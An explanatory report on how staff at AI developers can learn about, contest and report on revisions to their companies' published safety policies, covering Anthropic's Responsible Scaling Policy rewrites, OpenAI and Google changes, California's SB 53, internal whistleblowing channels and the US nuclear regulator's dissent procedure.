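# Employee voice over changes to AI developers' published safety policies

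## Published safety policies and the staff who work under them

A published safety policy states how an AI developer will assess and limit severe risks from its models, or which uses of them it will refuse. Anthropic calls its policy the Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI has a Preparedness Framework, and Google DeepMind has a Frontier Safety Framework. Google's AI Principles, which date from 2018, are an earlier, related document. The companies write these policies themselves and can usually revise them without the agreement of their staff or any outside party. After such a unilateral revision, the people who build and test the models may have to work under rules they would not have accepted. Employee voice refers to the ways they can influence or contest such a decision while staying in the job.

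### What the policies contain

Most of the policies rest on a conditional commitment that, if a model proves able to do a specified dangerous thing, the company will have specified safeguards in place before it goes further. Anthropic's policy of 2025, for example, set a threshold at the point where a model could significantly help someone with an undergraduate science degree to make and use a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. The company runs tests, called evaluations, to find out whether a model is near such a threshold. The safeguards are mainly security around the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model, which a thief could copy and run) and limits on what users can get the model to do.

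METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares the policies of twelve companies. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, found that all twelve described safeguards for models in use, some form of oversight, and a way of updating the policy. Nine set conditions under which the company would hold back a release, and eight set conditions under which it would halt development of the model. METR made these counts in December 2025, two months before Anthropic rewrote its policy.

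A commitment to halt development covers more risks than a commitment to hold back a release, because a trained model can do harm before any customer sees it. Someone can steal the weights, and the developer's own staff are already using the model. OpenAI's framework, as METR quotes it, accounts for this by requiring safeguards before release for models with "High" capability and during development for models with "Critical" capability, even if OpenAI never intends to release them.

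### Why companies publish them, and why they keep changing

METR proposed the idea of these policies in 2023, and Anthropic published the first one that September. Anthropic (2026) later explained that it had wanted to decide in advance how to handle risks that did not yet exist but could arrive quickly. It intended the policy to act as a "forcing function" inside the company, because teams would hurry to finish safeguards if they could not launch a model without them. Anthropic also hoped that rivals would copy the policy, that its thresholds would help people agree on how large the risks were, and that governments would be ready to coordinate by the time the most demanding safeguards were required.

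Within a few months of Anthropic publishing its safety policy, OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks. At the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, sixteen companies agreed to publish policies. California and New York have since passed laws that require large developers to publish such frameworks. Anthropic says that agreement about the risks did not follow and that governments acted more slowly than it had hoped.

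The policies also help with hiring. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Dario Amodei (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, writes that many of the company's recruits joined because of some responsible practice it was known for. He asks them to tell the companies they turned down why they did so, and reports that those companies then become much more interested in the practice. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the AI industry commentator Zvi Mowshowitz likes the mechanism but has a doubt about the evidence, because a candidate who wants to look like a good cultural fit has a reason to cite the practice whether or not it mattered. Still, if even some of these recruits are sincere, the policy helped persuade them to take the job.

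Companies call the policies living documents, meaning they expect to revise them as models and knowledge change. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect in July, is the ninth version since 2023 and the fifth of 2026. Some of these revisions have good technical grounds. Anthropic found its preset thresholds far more ambiguous than it had expected. Once its models could pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, the company could no longer make a strong argument that the risk was low, but the results did not show that the risk was high. Slower laboratory trials were also inconclusive, partly because more powerful models were out by the time the trials ended.

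Competition has driven other changes. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. In February 2026, version 3.0 separated what the company would do alone from what it thought the whole industry should do. Anthropic argued that if one careful developer stops while careless ones continue, the careless ones set the pace and the world may end up less safe.

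In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz credited the company with announcing the change openly, but argued that it had broken promises people had relied on and that this would make later promises harder to believe. He added that the policy comes down to trust, since the company can change it at any time. The technical grounds for revision explain why a company needs freedom to redraw a threshold or replace a test, but they don't answer his objection. The case for also letting it drop the commitment to stop depends on the argument about competitors.

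### Leaving, speaking up and the risk of dismissal

In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman distinguished two ways members can respond when their organisation is getting worse: exit, which means leaving, and voice, which means trying to change it from within. Managers can learn from exit that something is wrong, and from voice they can also learn what it is. Hirschman thought people use voice less when leaving is easy, though a believable threat to leave can make managers listen.

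AI researchers with offers from rival companies can leave easily, and some do. Mrinank Sharma, a safety researcher, quit Anthropic early in 2026. City AM's *Anthropic ditches AI safety policy to keep up with OpenAI* cites a report that he left partly because of changes to the company's safety policy. Anthropic still published version 3.0 of the policy after he left.

Staying and objecting carries a different risk, which is dismissal. Most US workers are employed at will, so either side may end the job at any time for any lawful reason. Under California's statute, a job of no fixed length may be ended "at the will of either party on notice to the other" (Justia, *CA Labor Code § 2922*, 2024). The two sides can agree to more secure terms. CalChamber also warns employers in *May I fire someone based on at-will status?* that at-will status alone does not protect them from most claims of wrongful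 termination, discrimination or retaliation (punishing a worker for raising a concern or acting with others). An at-will employee who objects to a new safety policy therefore needs to know whether a statute or contract forbids dismissal for that kind of objection.

### Should staff have a say at all?

Staff who run the evaluations and build the safeguards can often tell sooner than outsiders whether a revised policy will weaken that work. They are hard to replace, which gives a company reason to listen. They would lose some of this leverage if models came to do the research themselves, a possibility for which Anthropic already has a threshold. Staff who took the job because of the policy, perhaps turning down other offers, can fairly complain that the company has changed what they signed up for.

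However, nobody elected the staff, and the people whom a catastrophe would hurt have no part in either staff petitions or board meetings. Many staff hold equity, so their savings depend on the company's success. This does not necessarily make them favour haste, since Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that the company's shares jumped on the news of the pause. Staff also disagree among themselves, as Anthropic's did when Holden Karnofsky, who had joined after the company made its original commitments, argued for replacing those commitments with aspirational goals.

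### Three complaints that people confuse

An employee unhappy about a safety policy may be making any of three complaints, and each has different channels and legal protections.

An employee who thinks the company is violating the current version of its safety policy can report noncompliance, and companies have built channels for such reports. Under version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy, staff can report possible noncompliance anonymously or by name, to a choice of recipients, and the company commits to investigating and to protecting them from retaliation. California's Senate Bill 53 also requires a large developer to "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a safety framework, so breaking that framework can be unlawful. However, Anthropic addresses its legal duties in a separate Frontier Compliance Framework, so an employee who finds a breach of the better-known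 policy still has to check whether the legal document contains the same commitment.

This report covers objections to changes in a safety policy, which can arise even when the company is following the current text exactly. Anthropic's reporting channel covers noncompliance with its policy, so it does not cover objections to a properly adopted revision. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer (the staff member in charge of carrying out the policy) propose revisions, and the board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that elects a majority of the board. The policy gives staff no vote in this process. An objector's protection depends mostly on general employment law, in particular on whether she acted with colleagues, what her contract provides, and whether a court would treat the old policy as a promise to her.

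An employee may complain that a safety policy is unlawful or dangerous, whether or not it has been revised. A company can faithfully follow an unchanged policy and still break the law or put people at risk. An employee who reports this may be making a protected disclosure, which is a report of wrongdoing or danger that meets conditions set by statute. Punishing someone for making one is unlawful. The conditions usually concern what she reports, what she reasonably believes and whom she tells. Disliking a revision will not satisfy them, but evidence that the revision creates a serious danger might.

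Whether an employee can report conduct as noncompliance can depend on which version of the policy was in force. On its page of policy updates, Anthropic (2026) records that in 2024 it finished a round of evaluations three days later than its three-month interval allowed. The company judged the risk minimal and lengthened the interval to six months in its next version. An employee could have reported the delay as noncompliance before that revision. Under the new version the same delay would have complied, and an employee who thought six months too long could only have objected to the change. Anyone preparing a complaint therefore needs to know when the conduct occurred and when the new text took effect.

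### A sample case

Suppose a developer's policy commits it to stop training any model that crosses a danger threshold while the required safeguards are missing. The company then deletes this commitment and publishes the new text, which takes effect the same day. (Anthropic's rules would permit this timing, since they require publication on or before the effective date.) The board has properly approved the change. No model has yet crossed the threshold, so the company has not broken the old commitment. It explains that its rivals would not stop, and that stopping alone would only put them ahead.

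The company may still stop training when it sees fit. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reports that in November 2026 Anthropic delayed early training of its next model by six weeks to work on safety and security. Its chief executive described the delay as a proactive step, not a response to a particular risk. But after the deletion in the sample case, nobody can report the company for breaking its policy if it continues training without the safeguards.

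Three people object:

- A research engineer in San Francisco, whose employment is at will. She has access to internal discussion of the policy and a good chance of finding another job, but the company needs no reason to dismiss her.
- A research scientist in London with one year's service. Britain has no at-will rule, but his right to claim for ordinary unfair dismissal depends on how long he has worked there.
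- A model rater, who scores the model's answers so that the developer can train and test it. A staffing firm employs her and assigns her to the developer, which can ask the firm to end the assignment without itself dismissing anyone.

All three want the company to restore the commitment, or at least explain to its staff why it won't. If a model had crossed the threshold a week before the deletion and training had continued without the safeguards, they could also report that week's noncompliance.

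## Finding out what changed and who had the power to change it

All three objectors in the sample case want a deleted commitment back. Before they write to anyone, they need the exact words that were removed, the date the new text took effect and the names of the people who approved it. A manager can more easily dismiss a complaint that the policy has "got weaker" than one that quotes the old sentence with its section number and version.

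### How to read a revision

The best starting point is the full text of both the old and new versions, because a company's summary of its own edits can leave things out. Anthropic keeps the old versions on its policy updates page and provides redlines (copies with the edits marked) for versions 2.2, 3.1, 3.2 and 3.3. It provides none for version 3.0, the complete rewrite of February 2026, so anyone who wants to know what the rewrite removed has to compare it with version 2.2.

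Even Anthropic's own summaries of the changes differ. For version 3.1, the updates page describes two clarifications and some small style edits. The changelog at the back of the current policy, version 3.4, also lists a change in how Anthropic uses internal feedback on its Risk Reports, the assessments of its models' dangers that it publishes every three to six months. In version 3.0, Anthropic promised that separate internal reviewers would look for weak methods and missing evidence in each report. In the current version, it promises only to ask for internal feedback, which it may use to improve the report. An employee who expected to be one of those reviewers would consider this a substantive change.

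The next step is to sort the edits by how they affect the company's duties. A clarification does not change those duties. For example, version 3.1 added a statement that Anthropic may pause development whenever it sees fit, which the company says was already true.

Changing a threshold changes when a duty begins, and the new threshold can be stricter in one respect and looser in another. In version 3.0, the threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons covered models that could significantly help a capable team cause damage far beyond that of COVID-19. Since version 3.3, the damage need only be comparable to that of COVID-19, but the model must be able to substitute for one of a few hundred world-leading specialists. Someone who doesn't run the biological tests should ask a colleague who does before saying that this edit weakened the policy.

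Removed commitments are easy to miss because a clean copy of the new text doesn't show deletions. One way to find them is to search the old text, including footnotes, for words such as "will", "require" and "pause", and check whether each sentence containing them has a counterpart in the new text. The amendment clause, which sets out who must approve a change, is usually near the end under a heading such as "Governance".

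### What version 3.0 removed

Version 2.2 set out what Anthropic would do if a model needed safeguards, called AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), that the company could not put in place at once. Anthropic would first try interim measures that gave the same assurance. If those failed, it would withdraw the model from use or, where the problem was security, delete the weights. It would also monitor any new model during training and, if that model proved as capable as the one that needed the safeguards, "pause training until we have implemented the ASL-3 Security Standard". Anthropic had not yet defined the levels above ASL-3 but promised to describe the safeguards for each higher threshold before training or deploying a model that reached it.

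A footnote to the amendment clause qualified all this. Anthropic might lower its safeguards if another developer passed a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent ones. It would then have to acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to act. According to Williams and Freund in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, this exception applied only in an "extreme emergency" in 2023, and the second version of the policy broadened it.

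Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) turned the stronger safeguards into recommendations for the whole industry, adding that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". What survives of the commitment to delay is in an appendix about competitors:

- If Anthropic has, or is about to have, a "highly capable" model (roughly, one that could dramatically speed up AI research) and clear evidence that no competitor is close, it will delay as needed until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained.
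- If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument, it will match their level of safety, and delay if it must.
- If a competitor adopts a better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost, it will make a significant effort to match it, without necessarily delaying anything.

None of this requires a halt in the sample case, where rivals are close and would not stop. Anthropic also concedes in the appendix that it will often lack the information to tell which scenario applies. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, describes the competitor commitments as a signal of intentions, with little upside or downside. Mowshowitz points out that the default moved far, since the old footnote let Anthropic follow a reckless rival across a threshold and the new text lets it cross first.

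| Subject | Version 2.2 (May 2025) | Version 3.0 (February 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Halting training | Pause until ASL-3 security is in place | Delay only in the competitor scenarios above |
| Security against theft by states | Required at the highest AI-research threshold | Recommended to the whole industry |
| Written safety case once a model can do an entry-level researcher's job | Required | No equivalent duty |
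| Ways for staff to raise "any issues related to this policy" | Promised in a footnote | Absent |
| Publishing a new version | Before it takes effect | Before or on the day it takes effect |

The last two rows concern staff most directly, and Anthropic's announcement of the rewrite mentions neither. The company may well have kept its internal pathways for raising issues. But employees could once cite a public promise that those pathways would cover the policy itself, as well as breaches of it, and versions 3.0 and 3.4 don't contain that promise. The change in publication timing matters less, since the old rule set no minimum notice and the company could have met it with an hour's notice.

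Version 3.0 also added a requirement that Anthropic publish the Risk Reports and a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of public safety goals that the company says are not hard commitments. Williams and Freund stress that Anthropic kept every safeguard already in place, so the weakening concerns only what it will do about more capable models.

### The reasons for the rewrite and the replies to them

Anthropic's main argument is that if it stops alone, the least careful developers will set the pace. In its announcement, Anthropic added that a single company might be unable to meet the higher safeguards at all. It cited the research organisation RAND, which describes its own top security standard for model weights as "currently not possible". Anthropic could have kept the old structure by defining the higher levels so that compliance was easy, but it thought this would undermine the spirit of the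 policy.

Karnofsky gives another reason, based on his experience working under the old rules. A finding that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds would have obliged Anthropic to pause or slow down, which would have hurt the company badly. He felt enormous pressure to conclude that models lacked the relevant abilities, although he doesn't think the company made unreasonable calls. A heavy penalty for an honest result gives everyone above the people who run evaluations a reason to want a different one. One remedy is to remove the penalty. Another is to have someone outside the company judge the result, which version 3.0 requires only in narrow circumstances.

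Critics argue that a promise isn't a commitment if whoever made it can rewrite it. Karnofsky says "we can revise anytime" is nowhere near an accurate description, because he began pushing for the change in February 2025 and it took a year of effort. His account shows that revision was slow, but not that anyone outside the company's leadership and board could have stopped it.

Some of Anthropic's own staff seem to have believed the stronger reading. Mowshowitz quotes Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, as saying that Anthropic employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy was a binding commitment. He also reproduces an exchange in which Evan Hubinger, a researcher at Anthropic, told a sceptic that the conditions for pausing were "very clear". Hubinger has since said he meant that the policy clearly stated where the lines were, not that they would never move. Karnofsky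 accepts that Anthropic is responsible for the impression that it had bound itself. Habryka thinks that the old policy was unworkable and that Anthropic was right to abandon it, but that the company should still answer for breaking its word. An employee can likewise object to how the company treated people who relied on the old policy, without having to defend everything in it.

Williams and Freund wrote their assessment for the Centre for the Governance of AI but speak only for themselves. They were hostile to the change at first and became more favourable. They worry that Anthropic is now more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks, because breaking a public pause commitment would have drawn more scrutiny than a candid Risk Report will. They also worry that other companies may use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments, and they note that Anthropic still largely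 assesses itself. But they had doubted that Anthropic would ever pause, and they prefer honesty about constraints to a promise the company would not keep.

Their doubt looks weaker since November 2026, when, according to Scripps News, Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security could keep up. No general commitment to pause was in force, which supports Karnofsky's view that a company can act cautiously without binding itself. But staff could not have cited the policy to demand the pause, and they cannot cite it to object if the company ends the pause early.

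### Revisions since February 2026

Anthropic revised the policy four more times between April and July. The edits to one threshold show how much can depend on a definition. Version 2.2 had two thresholds for AI that does AI research, and version 3.0 replaced them with one, a model that could compress two years of progress at the 2018–2024 rate into a single year. Version 3.1 specified that this meant progress in what AI systems can do, not in researchers' productivity. Version 3.4 excluded the case where AI tools greatly speed up research but other factors slow it down enough that the overall pace stays level, since Anthropic reasoned that such a trend might continue without accelerating.

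The threshold mattered four months later, when Anthropic amended its share prospectus. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes the amendment, filed on 10 November, in which the company says it has met the threshold "based on what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress". The safety document for its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, dated the day before, says that this model had probably not met it. The two statements are compatible because the first concerns the direction of the company's research and the second concerns a single model.

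METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), an outside review based on extensive non-public data, agrees with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from its models as of 15 July was low. But it concludes that those models had plausibly already crossed the threshold. Version 3.4, with its revised definition of the threshold, had taken effect a week before 15 July. The timing does not show why Anthropic revised the definition, and Anthropic says the threshold has been hard to define. An employee arguing about whether the company crossed the threshold in July therefore needs to say first which definition she is using.

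Under version 2.2, a model that could dramatically accelerate AI progress would have required at least security against theft by states. Under version 3.4, crossing the threshold commits Anthropic to an outside review of any Risk Report that covers such a model and leaves important information out of its public version. The competitor scenarios also apply. The February deletion therefore began to matter within nine months, although a forecast about future models might not have triggered the old rule, which applied to a model's actual abilities.

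Version 3.4 appears to be the latest as of early December 2026, but another revision may be coming. According to UA.News' *Anthropic may soon reach the AI self-improvement threshold*, which relays a TechCrunch report, Anthropic also says in the prospectus that it is considering an update to preserve human control over the development of its most advanced models. An employee who checked only the policy page would have missed both disclosures.

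Employees tracking changes also need to watch documents other than the policy. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for August has a section on changes to the policy since the previous report, including changes in governance and review. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) archives Roadmap goals that the company has completed or meaningfully modified. One was to build an internal method for breaking its own safeguards that matched the combined efforts of the outsiders it pays to break them. Anthropic removed this goal from the Roadmap after completing it in October 2026, ahead of the January 2027 target. The policy sets out no board approval for changing a Roadmap goal, so a commitment becomes easier to change when it moves from the policy to the Roadmap. The company says only that it will strive not to make goals less ambitious just because it can't meet them.

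### Who can approve a change at Anthropic

The rewrite left the amendment clause almost unchanged. The board still approves changes in consultation with the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which cannot veto the wording. The Trust influences the text mainly indirectly, through its power to elect a majority of the directors.

The Trust has firmer powers over how Anthropic applies the policy. Since version 3.2, of April 2026, it can request an outside review of a Risk Report, the choice of reviewers needs its approval, and the company must brief it regularly. A more important power dates from version 3.0, which requires both the board and the Trust to approve the Risk Report if a decision to go ahead depends heavily on the argument that rivals' models are dangerous anyway. The Trust could therefore reject that argument in a particular case, even though it could not stop the board from writing it into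 the policy.

The company does not have to consult its staff about a revision, but they can still have some influence. Karnofsky mentions a fair amount of discussion inside the company about whether the Roadmap would be as powerful as the old commitments, and he received private feedback on previews of the new policy. An employee who hears that a revision is being prepared will probably have more influence by commenting on the draft than by waiting for the published text.

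The policy does promise staff information, but version 3.4 narrowed that promise. All regular-clearance employees used to receive the unredacted Risk Reports. Anthropic now promises these to at least 200 employees and gives the others a minimally redacted version, explaining that some of the material is highly sensitive and the company is growing. It expects employees who see the full report to speak up if the public version leaves out something important, but the Responsible Scaling Officer, the chief executive, the board or the Trust decides whether it does. Full-time employees also receive the complete Roadmap. A model rater who works for a staffing firm would probably see only the public versions of the Risk Reports and the Roadmap.

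### How OpenAI and Google changed theirs

OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework in April 2025, ten months before Anthropic's rewrite, and included its own clause on competitors. If another developer releases a system with dangerous capabilities and no comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own requirements. It must first confirm that this has happened, judge that the adjustment does not meaningfully add to the overall risk of severe harm, acknowledge the adjustment publicly and keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's. Staff can check OpenAI's actions against these specific conditions, which a general right to revise would not allow. OpenAI also stopped tracking persuasion as a risk under the framework and left it to other company policies. As at Anthropic, the wider staff have no vote on changes to the framework. An internal Safety Advisory Group reviews proposed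 changes and makes a recommendation, OpenAI's leadership decides, and a board committee oversees the process.

Google's change is easier to interpret because it removed a whole list. The AI Principles of 2018, which followed a staff protest over military work, named applications that Google would not pursue, including weapons and surveillance that violates internationally accepted norms. In February 2025 the company replaced them with a version that has no such list and instead promises oversight and due diligence in line with widely accepted principles of international law and human rights. James Manyika and Demis Hassabis, the executives who announced the change, pointed to global competition for leadership in AI and argued that democracies should lead. An employee asked to work on a weapons contract can no longer point to a sentence that rules it out. She has to argue that the company's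 oversight of the contract is inadequate, which is much harder to establish from inside one team.

### What the law requires when a company revises its policy

California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026 and covers companies that develop the largest models and have annual revenue above $500 million. A company that materially changes its safety framework must publish the new text and a justification within 30 days. The framework must also describe how the company will review and update it, so the statute in effect requires an amendment clause. If a company breaks its own framework, the Attorney General can seek a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation.

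Under these duties, the company can still weaken its framework if it explains the change and continues to cover the subjects the statute lists. The duties apply to the document the company uses to comply with the statute. At Anthropic that is the separate Frontier Compliance Framework, so a change to the Responsible Scaling Policy alone may not trigger the 30-day rule. An employee should compare both documents before and after a revision. If only the voluntary policy has changed, the compliance framework may still contain the commitment she wants to keep.

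New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, after agreeing with legislators to make it similar to California's law. Its duties were due to begin on 1 January 2027, so it does not apply to revisions made in 2026.

Federal law could displace both SB 53 and the RAISE Act. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and asked for proposals for a federal law to override them. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, but Congress can override it or a court can block it, so anyone relying on either act should check whether that has happened.

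In the European Union, developers can sign a Code of Practice to show that they comply with the AI Act. Signatories must keep a changelog of how and why they updated their safety framework, and must give the EU's AI Office the updated text within five business days of confirming it. The office therefore sees a revision sooner than California's deadline would require and without redactions, but the public may see only a summary.

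Neither the state laws nor the Code requires a company to consult its staff or give them a vote before it revises a framework. SB 53 protects certain employees who report serious dangers. The Code comes closest to recognising disagreement, because it lists letting staff challenge decisions about severe risks among the signs of a healthy risk culture. An employee in London or San Francisco could quote that passage to a company that has signed it, but it gives her no right to an answer.

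## Objecting through the company's own channels

Once the engineer in San Francisco can quote the deleted sentence, she can ask her manager, or the people who wrote the new text, why they removed it. Formal channels matter if nobody gives her a proper answer, or if she doesn't want her manager to know who is asking. AI companies built most of these channels to catch people breaking rules, so the channels are poorly suited to objections to a new rule.

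### Reporting a breach at Anthropic

In December 2025 Anthropic published its rules for reporting noncompliance with its Responsible Scaling Policy. *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025), by the AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), outlines them. AIWI is a non-profit in Germany that supports people inside AI companies who want to report a danger. The rules covered employees and board members. They also seemed to cover research partners and the outside organisations that test Anthropic's models, but AIWI could not tell how far they extended to contract workers.

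Someone who wants to stay anonymous reports through NAVEX, an outside firm that runs hotlines for employers. Under the December text, the report goes to the Responsible Scaling Officer, at the time Jared Kaplan, one of Anthropic's founders. If it concerns his conduct, it goes instead to the company's president, Daniela Amodei. She is also a founder and is the chief executive's sister, so neither recipient is independent of management. Under version 2.2 of the safety policy, in force at the time, the officer was to update the board regularly on substantial cases and overall trends. A minor report might therefore reach the directors only as part of a trend.

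Anthropic released revised rules to staff in February 2026, the same month as the major rewrite, and published them in March. The revision added reporting channels, brought the rules into line with version 3.0 and let employees make informal inquiries about possible violations. An inquiry suits an employee who isn't sure she has seen a violation. An engineer could ask, for example, whether one of the commitments about competitors applies to a model now in training, without accusing anyone.

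A hotline can hide an employee's name, but her report may still identify her if only a dozen people have seen the data she cites. If she goes to a named person instead, she has to rely on confidentiality. Responding to a survey by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that grades AI developers on safety, Anthropic said it offers this confidentiality (*Whistleblowing policies*, 2025).

In the sample case, these rules cover the week of training without the safeguards but not the deletion. The officer who receives reports would himself have helped to propose the deletion. Under version 3.4, the employee could report the company only for ignoring its commitments about competitors, or for relying on rivals' recklessness without the approval of the board and the Trust.

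Anthropic's *Voluntary Commitments* lists a general forum where staff can suggest safety improvements. An employee could also object to a policy revision there, but the board would not have to reply. Anthropic also told the Future of Life Institute that its whistleblowing policy covered credible safety concerns that may not involve breaking a specific rule, as well as pressure to compromise safety standards. It had not published that policy, so only people inside the company can check whether it would cover an objection to a revision.

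### OpenAI's two tracks

OpenAI (2026) accepts a wider range of complaints under its Raising Concerns Policy, which it revised in January. The policy applies to everyone who works for the company, including contract staff, and separates misconduct from "AI Safety Concerns". Misconduct includes breaking the law and intentionally violating OpenAI's safety policies. An AI Safety Concern is any good-faith concern that the company's technology could harm customers, third parties or society. OpenAI's examples include noncompliance with the Preparedness Framework and insufficient safeguards against known risks.

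The engineer's objection could qualify as an AI Safety Concern, because she would not have to show that anyone broke a rule. But OpenAI handles safety concerns differently from reports of misconduct. For misconduct, it aims to acknowledge the report within two business days. It checks for conflicts of interest, assigns an investigator who collects documents and interviews people, and normally updates the reporter within 30 days. For a safety concern, the Compliance team asks relevant experts whether the right people made the decision with enough information. The team may pass the matter to senior leadership, the internal Safety Advisory Group or the board's Safety and Security Committee. It may also conclude that the company made a business or policy decision with the appropriate people involved. OpenAI says this review is not a formal investigation, and OpenAI sets no deadline for it.

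In the sample case, the board properly approved the deletion, so Compliance could close the matter without anyone judging whether the deletion was wise. The engineer would do better to identify something the directors did not know, such as a test result that arrived after their vote, because the review covers what information they had. OpenAI also asks staff to consider whether a decision they dislike was well meant, well reasoned and properly debated. If it was, the company tells them, "disagreement alone does not mean something has gone wrong".

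If the week of training without safeguards was an intentional breach of the framework, it is misconduct and OpenAI would investigate. An accidental breach is only a safety concern, so she should include any evidence of intent. The model rater could report the breach too. OpenAI tells contract workers to go to their own employer first, but makes exceptions for emergencies and matters involving OpenAI employees.

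OpenAI forbids retaliation against anyone who reasonably believes that a safety concern needs more attention. It does not count "honest feedback or performance management" as retaliation, so there could still be disputes over whether a bad review was retaliatory. Staff will also judge the promise by how OpenAI treats people who disagree with the company, including the three safety researchers it dismissed in October 2026 for reasons they contest.

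### What Google DeepMind discloses

In a Future of Life Institute survey, Google DeepMind cited Google's public code of conduct and several internal policies. It said staff can anonymously report breaches of its public safety framework, as well as credible safety concerns that may not break any policy. It also said it acknowledges reports within seven days, gives an update within 30 and reaches an outcome within 90, and that staff may go to its leadership or to regulators if it misses these deadlines. OpenAI, answering the same survey before its January revision, reported no fixed timelines. The Future of Life Institute's *Whistleblowing Policy Transparency* (2025) found that Google DeepMind had no public-facing whistleblowing policy, so outsiders cannot check its answers against a published policy.

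In *Why I Left Google DeepMind*, former research scientist Turner (2026) describes trying to stop Google from letting the Pentagon use its AI for any lawful purpose, which he feared would include autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. Google had deleted its ban on weapons work a year earlier, so he had no rule to cite. Senior managers assured him that the company would not sign such a deal. He wrote a 25-page proposal for contract terms and an internal review body, and sent it on 1 April to Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind's chief executive.

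Hassabis told Turner to have two senior policy staff evaluate his proposal. Neither answered at first, and then one sent him to their subordinates, who liked the proposal but told him to expect no response for months. Google signed the deal in late April while he was still waiting, and Turner resigned. This is only his side of the story, and he acknowledges that the policy staff may have had a legitimate reason he did not know about. He also cites a Bloomberg report that Google left a Pentagon drone contest in February after an internal ethics review, so the company does sometimes turn down military work on ethical grounds. But no rule required anyone to answer him by a particular date.

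### The channel California requires

California's SB 53 requires large developers to run a reasonable internal process for anonymous reports. The law firm Greenberg Traurig explains the follow-up duties in *California Expands Whistleblower Retaliation Protections for Employees in the AI Sector* (2025). Every month, the company must tell the person who made the report how its investigation is going and what it has done in response. Every quarter, it must give a summary of the reports and its responses to its officers and directors, except any whom a report implicates.

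The guarantee applies only to "covered employees", meaning those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* notes that a broad reading could include anyone who works on information security, while a narrow one could include only part of the safety team, and that a court may have to decide. The guarantee excludes contractors and anyone whose employment is not under California law. The model rater and the scientist in London therefore have no statutory right to this channel, although a company may let them use it.

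A covered employee can report that the company has violated SB 53, or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety through a catastrophic risk. The statute defines a catastrophic risk as one of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident of certain kinds. The Institute for Law & AI notes that changing the compliance framework without the required justification violates SB 53. If the company in the sample case publishes a justification, the engineer would have to argue that training a particular model without the deleted safeguards creates the danger, which is hard to do before any model has crossed the threshold.

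An employee acting in good faith can use the anonymous channel, but the statute protects her from retaliation only if she has reasonable cause for her belief. An employee with an honest but poorly supported worry could use the channel correctly and still have no claim under that provision if her employer identified and punished her.

### How far staff can rely on these channels

AIWI's *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) compared OpenAI's revision with SB 53 and with 13 recommendations AIWI had made on the previous version. It found that OpenAI had at least partly met eight of the recommendations, and called the policy the most comprehensive of any leading AI developer. But OpenAI had not committed to the monthly updates or the quarterly summaries, and offered no appeal and no separate route for complaints about senior leaders. OpenAI may do some of this in practice without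 writing it down. AIWI also credits OpenAI with introducing deadlines, but they apply only to misconduct reports and would not help an employee objecting to a change to a safety policy.

By AIWI's count in December 2025, four of six major AI developers had not published a whistleblowing policy. The Information reported that one company, which it did not name, responded to AIWI's campaign to get these policies published by sending the group a cease-and-desist letter.

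AIWI advises staff to see an independent lawyer before they raise anything serious, since a company's promise not to retaliate may be unenforceable and the company's lawyers represent the company. In its piece on Anthropic, AIWI writes that 95% of the retaliation cases documented by the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) involved people who had first reported internally. It adds that 75% of successful SEC whistleblowers in 2021 had also reported internally first. Much of the 95% therefore reflects how common internal reporting is, and an employer can hardly punish a reporter it doesn't know about. Someone who wants a voluntary commitment restored has little choice but to object internally, because only the company can restore it.

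### How the US nuclear regulator handles dissent

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses nuclear power plants, has a procedure for staff who think an established position is wrong. It calls their objection a differing professional opinion. The subject can be technical, legal or a matter of policy, and the dissenter does not have to allege that anyone broke a rule. NRC (2023) set out the steps in a directive:

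1. The employee discusses the disagreement with a supervisor and, if that fails, files a written opinion. Someone who wants confidentiality can ask a manager to file it for them.
2. A programme manager screens the opinion and assigns it to a senior official, usually the head of an office or region.
3. A panel of employees who know the subject reviews it. The dissenter takes part in setting up the panel.
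4. The official considers the panel's report and gives the dissenter a decision with reasons.
5. The dissenter can appeal to the agency's executive director or, for some offices, to the commissioners.

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) aimed to decide on an objection within 135 business days and to settle an appeal within 77. The agency gives employees time during work hours to prepare their case. Contractors can use the procedure too, and their firm can ask the agency for extra money to cover the cost. Once the agency has decided, employees and contractors who still disagree must carry out their assigned work. A separate procedure, non-concurrence, lets staff object while a position is still under review.

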